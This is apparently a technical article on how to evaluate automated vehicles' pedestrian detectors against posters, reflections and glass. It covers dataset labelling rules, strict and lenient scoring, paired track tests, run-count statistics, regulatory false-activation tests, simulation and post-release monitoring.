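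| Dataset | Label on a poster of a person | What the detector learns from it | Score for reporting it as a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroCity Persons | Separate class | Background, or a class of its own if the developer trains one | Error, unless the tester chooses the lenient policy |
| CityPersons | Ignore region | Nothing | Neither right nor wrong |
| Waymo Open Dataset | None | Background | Error |
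| Open Images | Person, with a depiction attribute | Person, unless the developer uses the attribute | Depends on whether the tester uses the attribute |

People behind glass need a separate rule. EuroCity Persons tags them and ignores them in scoring. Waymo's rules exclude most people inside vehicles but do not mention people inside buildings. Vats and colleagues also give a condensed version of Waymo's rules, which adds "indoor pedestrians" to the exclusions. Under that version, correctly detecting a customer in a café counts as an error.

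People who build lidar datasets face the same choices. The instructions for *Mixed Signals*, which combines lidar data from three vehicles and a roadside unit, tell annotators not to label reflections. They are less clear about doubtful objects, which one line says to leave unlabelled and another says to put in an "unsure" category.

To test whether a vehicle handles reflections properly, testers need to label each reflection rather than leave it unlabelled, because the vehicle should discard the image's position but keep track of the real person. For *When Depth Lies* (2026), a test of vision-language models on mirrors, annotators outlined real objects and their reflections and recorded which reflection belonged to which object. With labels like these on street scenes, a tester could count how often software discards a reflection and loses the person along with it. The lidar labels by Zhao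 and Schwertfeger also separate false reflected points from points on real objects behind glass.

### Labels that break their own rules

Vats and colleagues found that Waymo's labels often violate Waymo's own guidelines. In one scene they show, the labels follow a rule and then break it shortly afterwards. They therefore put together a set of 101 images whose labels strictly follow the guidelines. They do not report how often the original errors involved posters.

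Labelling errors can change a test result. For *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets*, researchers relabelled one set of driving images three times, using different criteria, and found that the performance of three detectors varied with the labels. Removing clear errors helped only some of the detectors find real objects, and some labels were still debatable after the relabelling.

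Annotators can measure their consistency. In *When Depth Lies*, a second annotator independently relabelled a random 20% of each batch of 100 images. If the average overlap between the two sets of outlines was below 0.85, a third person relabelled the whole batch from scratch. This catches careless outlines, but it misses errors that both annotators make because they misunderstand the rule in the same way.

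A vision-language model could help find suspicious labels. *CorrMem* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2026) gave such models Waymo's full rules and asked them to outline the pedestrians in the same 101 images. On the first attempt, the outlines overlapped with the correct ones by an average of 74% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 84% for the newer GPT-6.1 Terra. These averages rose to 84% and 86% when a second model instance criticised the outlines and the system stored lessons from successful corrections for use on later images.

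These scores cover every rule, including those on umbrellas and bicycles, so they do not measure how well the models reject posters. In one failure, people and bags pictured on a poster looked so much like real ones that the system retrieved a lesson about real bags. A human auditor also judged about one in ten stored lessons wrong. A model like this is better suited to choosing images for a person to check than to correcting labels by itself.

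### Strict and lenient scores

Suppose a detector produces 60 false positives on 1,000 images, 25 of them on depictions. A strict score counts all 60, or 0.060 per image. A lenient score of the same results leaves out the depictions and counts 35, or 0.035 per image.

The choice can also change which of two detectors looks better:

| Detector | False positives | On depictions | Strict score | Lenient score |
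|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 25 | 0.060 | 0.035 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 0.050 | 0.045 |

Detector B scores better than detector A under strict scoring but worse under lenient scoring. A buyer who worries about posters should choose B, but would choose A if the supplier published only the lenient score.

Lenient scoring can also lower the published miss rate. Researchers usually compare miss rates at a fixed number of false positives per image. If that number is 0.060, the developer of detector A can lower the confidence threshold until 25 more false positives of other kinds appear. The detector then finds more people, so its miss rate falls, although it is no better at telling posters from people.

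Even the strict score depends on how many posters the test images contain. Detector A's 25 errors would be a poor result if the images contained only 50 depictions of people (50%), but a fairly good one if they contained 500 (5%). A tester should therefore also report the share of depictions that the detector mistakes for pedestrians.

EuroCity Persons already has the labels for this. Braun and colleagues withhold the test labels, but academic and non-profit researchers can use the training and validation labels for non-commercial work. The validation set has roughly 4,700 images. Anyone with access to those labels and a current detector could calculate the missing rate, provided the detector was not trained on the same images.

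### Giving more weight to people nearby

An average over all labelled pedestrians can hide errors on the few the car might hit. The usual pedestrian score on CityPersons covers people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Feifel and colleagues object that most of these people are far away, and that the criteria can exclude someone standing directly in front of the vehicle.

They instead sort the labelled people into five groups. Three contain people hidden by objects, by other people or by both. The other two contain clearly visible people, with those at least 190 pixels tall in the foreground group and the rest in the background group. Only 348 of the 1,617 clearly visible people are in the foreground.

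The 190-pixel limit comes from the 22-metre braking distance described earlier. In their formula, v is the speed, μ the friction between tyre and road, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the processing time:

distance = 2 m + 4 m + v² / (2 × μ × g) + v × t.

The 2 metres are a margin, and the 4 metres are the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car. At 30 km/h, with μ = 0.3 for a slippery road and t = 0.4 seconds, the last two terms round up to 12 and 4 metres.

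The same formula gives 45 metres at 50 km/h, the highest speed that the draft requirement allows. A person 1.7 metres tall appears only about 93 pixels tall at that distance, so a tester would need a limit much lower than 190 pixels. Even at 30 km/h, the 190-pixel limit is too high for children. A child 1.1 metres tall does not reach it until the car is about 14 metres away, so a child 20 metres ahead counts as background. A limit based on distance would avoid this error.

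Feifel and colleagues trained four detector designs 11 times each and calculated two average miss rates for each design. The usual one includes distant people and counts every false positive. The other includes only foreground people and counts only ghost detections, which are false positives unrelated to any real pedestrian.

| Detector design | Usual miss rate | Foreground miss rate, counting only ghosts | 95% confidence interval for the foreground rate |
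|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.2% to 2.0% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 2.8% | 2.5% to 3.1% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 2.2% | 1.9% to 2.4% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 1.9% | 1.2% to 2.5% |

MDLA-UP-34 ranks second on the usual score but last on the foreground score. FPN-ResNet-50 ranks last on the usual score but close to the best on the foreground score. This is good evidence that a developer should not choose a detector by the usual score alone. The paper has a 2022 copyright notice, so its ranking is weak evidence about current detectors.

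The ghost counts probably include few errors on posters. The test images come from CityPersons, which labels posters and reflections as ignore regions, and the team leaves ignored boxes out of the evaluation. To count errors on posters, a tester would have to apply the method to labels that treat posters as background.

These image scores don't measure the performance of the whole vehicle, because they leave out tracking, other sensors and the decision to brake. Waymo's *FAQ* rules out using its dataset to evaluate real-life vehicle performance, because the recordings mix manual and automated driving without marking which is which.

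### Paired tests on a track

A track test can cover the whole chain from camera to brakes. A tester places a life-size picture of a person on a panel at the roadside and records three kinds of run, at the same place and speed and in the same light:

- **Picture alone.** The car should drive past.
- **Dummy alone.** A pedestrian test dummy moves into the lane, and the car should brake.
- **Dummy in front of the picture.** The dummy starts in front of the panel and makes the same movement, and the car should brake just as early.

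A car that ignored everything at the roadside would pass the run with only the picture, and one that braked for anything shaped like a person would pass both runs that include the dummy. Only the run that combines the picture and the dummy can show whether a car's software rejects the person along with the picture.

| Picture alone | Dummy alone | Dummy in front of picture | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
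| Drives past | Brakes | Brakes as early | The car handles this setting correctly |
| Brakes | Brakes | Brakes as early | It takes the picture for a person but suppresses nobody |
| Drives past | Brakes | Brakes late or not at all | It suppresses the person near the picture |
| Drives past | Does not brake | Does not brake | It does not respond to the dummy, so the test cannot detect suppression |

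The third outcome has another possible cause, because a flatness test can also reject someone in front of a plain wall. The tester should therefore repeat the runs with a blank panel. If the car still brakes late for the dummy, the flat surface is the more likely cause. If it brakes late only when the dummy is in front of the printed person, the picture is the more likely cause.

The tester should record when the car starts braking as well as whether it brakes. Suppose a car at 50 km/h stops 2 metres short of the dummy when no picture is present. If the picture delays braking by 0.3 seconds, the car travels about 4 metres farther before braking. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², it then hits the dummy at about 20 km/h.

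The picture should closely resemble the dummy. A detector may classify a photograph of a real person as human more readily than it does the dummy, making the comparison unfair. A life-size photograph of the dummy in the same clothes removes this difference. The tester can then vary the gap between the dummy and the panel, since a gap of 0.2 metres is much harder for a flatness test than one of 2 metres.

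A roadside panel tests only part of the problem because it stands outside the car's path. Putting the panel in the lane does not solve this, because the car should stop for a solid panel whatever is printed on it. A figure projected onto the lane is a better test, because the car can safely drive over it. The tester can also put the panel on the outside of a bend, or print a figure on the rear corner of a stopped bus that the car has to pass.

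The tester should do the runs in random order, so that changing light does not favour one kind of run. If the car stores the positions of known panels, the tester should move the panel or clear the record between runs. Otherwise the later runs would test the car's use of stored positions as well as its perception.

### How many runs are enough?

A car that brakes correctly in ten runs out of ten could still fail once in every ten. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives, for small p,

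p ≈ 3 / n.

If a vehicle completes n test runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Under the draft requirement, suppression may affect no more than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians who need a response. Showing this would take 30,000 runs without a failure. At five minutes a run, that is 2,500 hours of testing, or more than 300 eight-hour days. The limit of 1 in 5,000 for each of the four listed groups would take another 15,000 runs per group. Track tests can identify a car that often suppresses detections of real people, but they cannot practically establish rates this low.

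A perfect score on a small test set establishes little. Most of Feifel and colleagues' detectors could find all 348 foreground pedestrians. If a detector's threshold had been fixed in advance, that result would put an upper bound of about 0.9% on its miss rate. But the team chose the thresholds after seeing these same pedestrians, so the true miss rates could be higher.

The runs must also be independent. Suppose a tester uses 30 posters ten times each, and the car responds the same way to a given poster every time. The 300 runs contain only 30 independent results, and the bound is 10% instead of 1%. Testing more posters, places and clothes gives more information than repeating the same run.

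The same rule applies to distance. If a car drives D kilometres without a needless brake, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/D per kilometre. Showing that a car meets the draft limit of one hard needless brake per 10,000 km therefore takes 30,000 km of driving without one. For the limit on gentler needless braking, one per 100 km, it takes 300 km.

A car can have a few needless brakes and still meet the limit, but it then needs a longer test:

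| Hard needless brakes in the test | Distance needed to show fewer than one per 10,000 km |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 km |
| 1 | 47,000 km |
| 2 | 63,000 km |
| 5 | 105,000 km |

The tester has to fix the distance in advance, because a developer who kept driving until the results looked good would pass too often. The shortest test also fails many good cars. A car that brakes needlessly once per 20,000 km, half the rate the limit allows, has only a 22% chance of covering 30,000 km without an event.

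One car that covers 12,000 km a year would take two and a half years to complete the shortest test. A fleet of 1,000 driverless cars, each covering 200 km a day, would take less than four hours. But if the whole fleet drives the same few streets, it passes the same posters repeatedly, and the result may not hold in another city or once the posters change.

### Official false-activation tests

Some rules for emergency braking include false-activation tests, in which the car must not brake. The US rule FMVSS 127, as NHTSA issued it in 2024, has two, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay across trenches. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. The car fails if automatic braking adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to its deceleration. The rule originally gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply.

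Neither test uses an image of a person. The steel plate mainly challenges radar, which receives a strong echo from metal lying flat on the road. The parked cars test whether the software can tell what is in the vehicle's path. A camera-based system could pass both tests and still brake for an image of a person projected onto the lane.

UN Regulation No. 152 is more general. Its original version requires the manufacturer to design the system to avoid emergency braking when no collision is imminent, and to demonstrate this in a safety assessment. An assessor could ask about posters under that wording but does not have to. Whether the tests cover posters is also a question for Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, whose protocols changed for 2026, and for China's emergency-braking rules. A pass is evidence of how a vehicle responds to posters only if the false-activation tests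 include a picture of a person.

### What simulation can and cannot replace

Simulation allows many more runs than a track does. For example, twenty poster positions, six speeds, ten kinds of light and 25 sets of clothing make 30,000 combinations. Simulation is a good way to find geometric errors, such as a car that brakes for a hoarding on a bend only at certain speeds.

But 30,000 simulated runs without a failure put an upper limit only on the failure rate in the simulation. For example, Gomez-Donoso and colleagues' flatness test, with the same settings, rejected fewer pictures on real streets than in simulation.

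Glass is particularly hard to simulate. The program has to calculate how much light the pane reflects at each angle, separately for the camera and the lidar, because coated glass affects them differently. It also has to trace lidar pulses that bounce off the pane to a person and back. If it treats glass as only transparent, the simulated glass will produce no reflections. To check the simulated lidar, a developer could model the rooms in Zhao and Schwertfeger's 48,024 labelled lidar scans and compare the share of false reflected points. Street windows would still need their own measurements.

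Many screens flicker too fast for people to notice, so a camera with a short exposure may record dark bands or miss part of the picture. At night, a screen can also be so bright that the camera loses detail in a printed poster or real person next to it. A simulation that pastes a video onto a flat surface reproduces neither effect.

The tester can check a simulation by recreating some of the track runs in it. If the detector's scores and the moment of braking differ noticeably between the track and the simulation, the other simulated runs are weak evidence for that kind of scene.

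### Monitoring after release

Needless braking is fairly easy to monitor. The car can store a few seconds of sensor data whenever it brakes hard, and reviewers can then check what was in front of it. In a car with driver assistance, if the driver presses the accelerator during the braking, that suggests the braking was unnecessary.

There is no such signal when the car mistakes a real person for an image, so the car has to record every figure it rejects as an image. It can often check these decisions a moment later, when it is closer. The stereo cameras in the earlier example have a depth error of about 0.9 metres at 46 metres, but only about 4 centimetres at 10 metres. If a figure that the car rejected as flat at 46 metres has the depth of a body at 10 metres, it was probably a real person. The developer then learns of the error even if that person never stepped into the road.

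This check can miss some errors, because a person who leans against a poster may look flat at both distances, and a reflection has the depth of a body wherever the car is. Reviewers should also look at a random sample of rejected figures, including those where the two measurements agree.

A fleet can collect evidence far faster than a test track. If each of 1,000 cars meets five pedestrians a day who require a response, the fleet reaches 30,000 such encounters in six days, with different people in different places. Because these encounters involve real people, a developer would need strong evidence from tracks and recordings before testing this way.

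A software update weakens the evidence collected so far. Even when Feifel and colleagues retrained the same detector design on the same data, the threshold needed to find the foreground pedestrians varied greatly, as did the number of ghosts at that threshold. Before releasing a new version, a developer can run it on the stored recordings and check whether it rejects any people the old version accepted. But if the new version would have braked earlier or later than the old one did, the rest of the recording no longer matches what the car's sensors would have recorded, and the developer has to test that scene again on the track or in the simulator.
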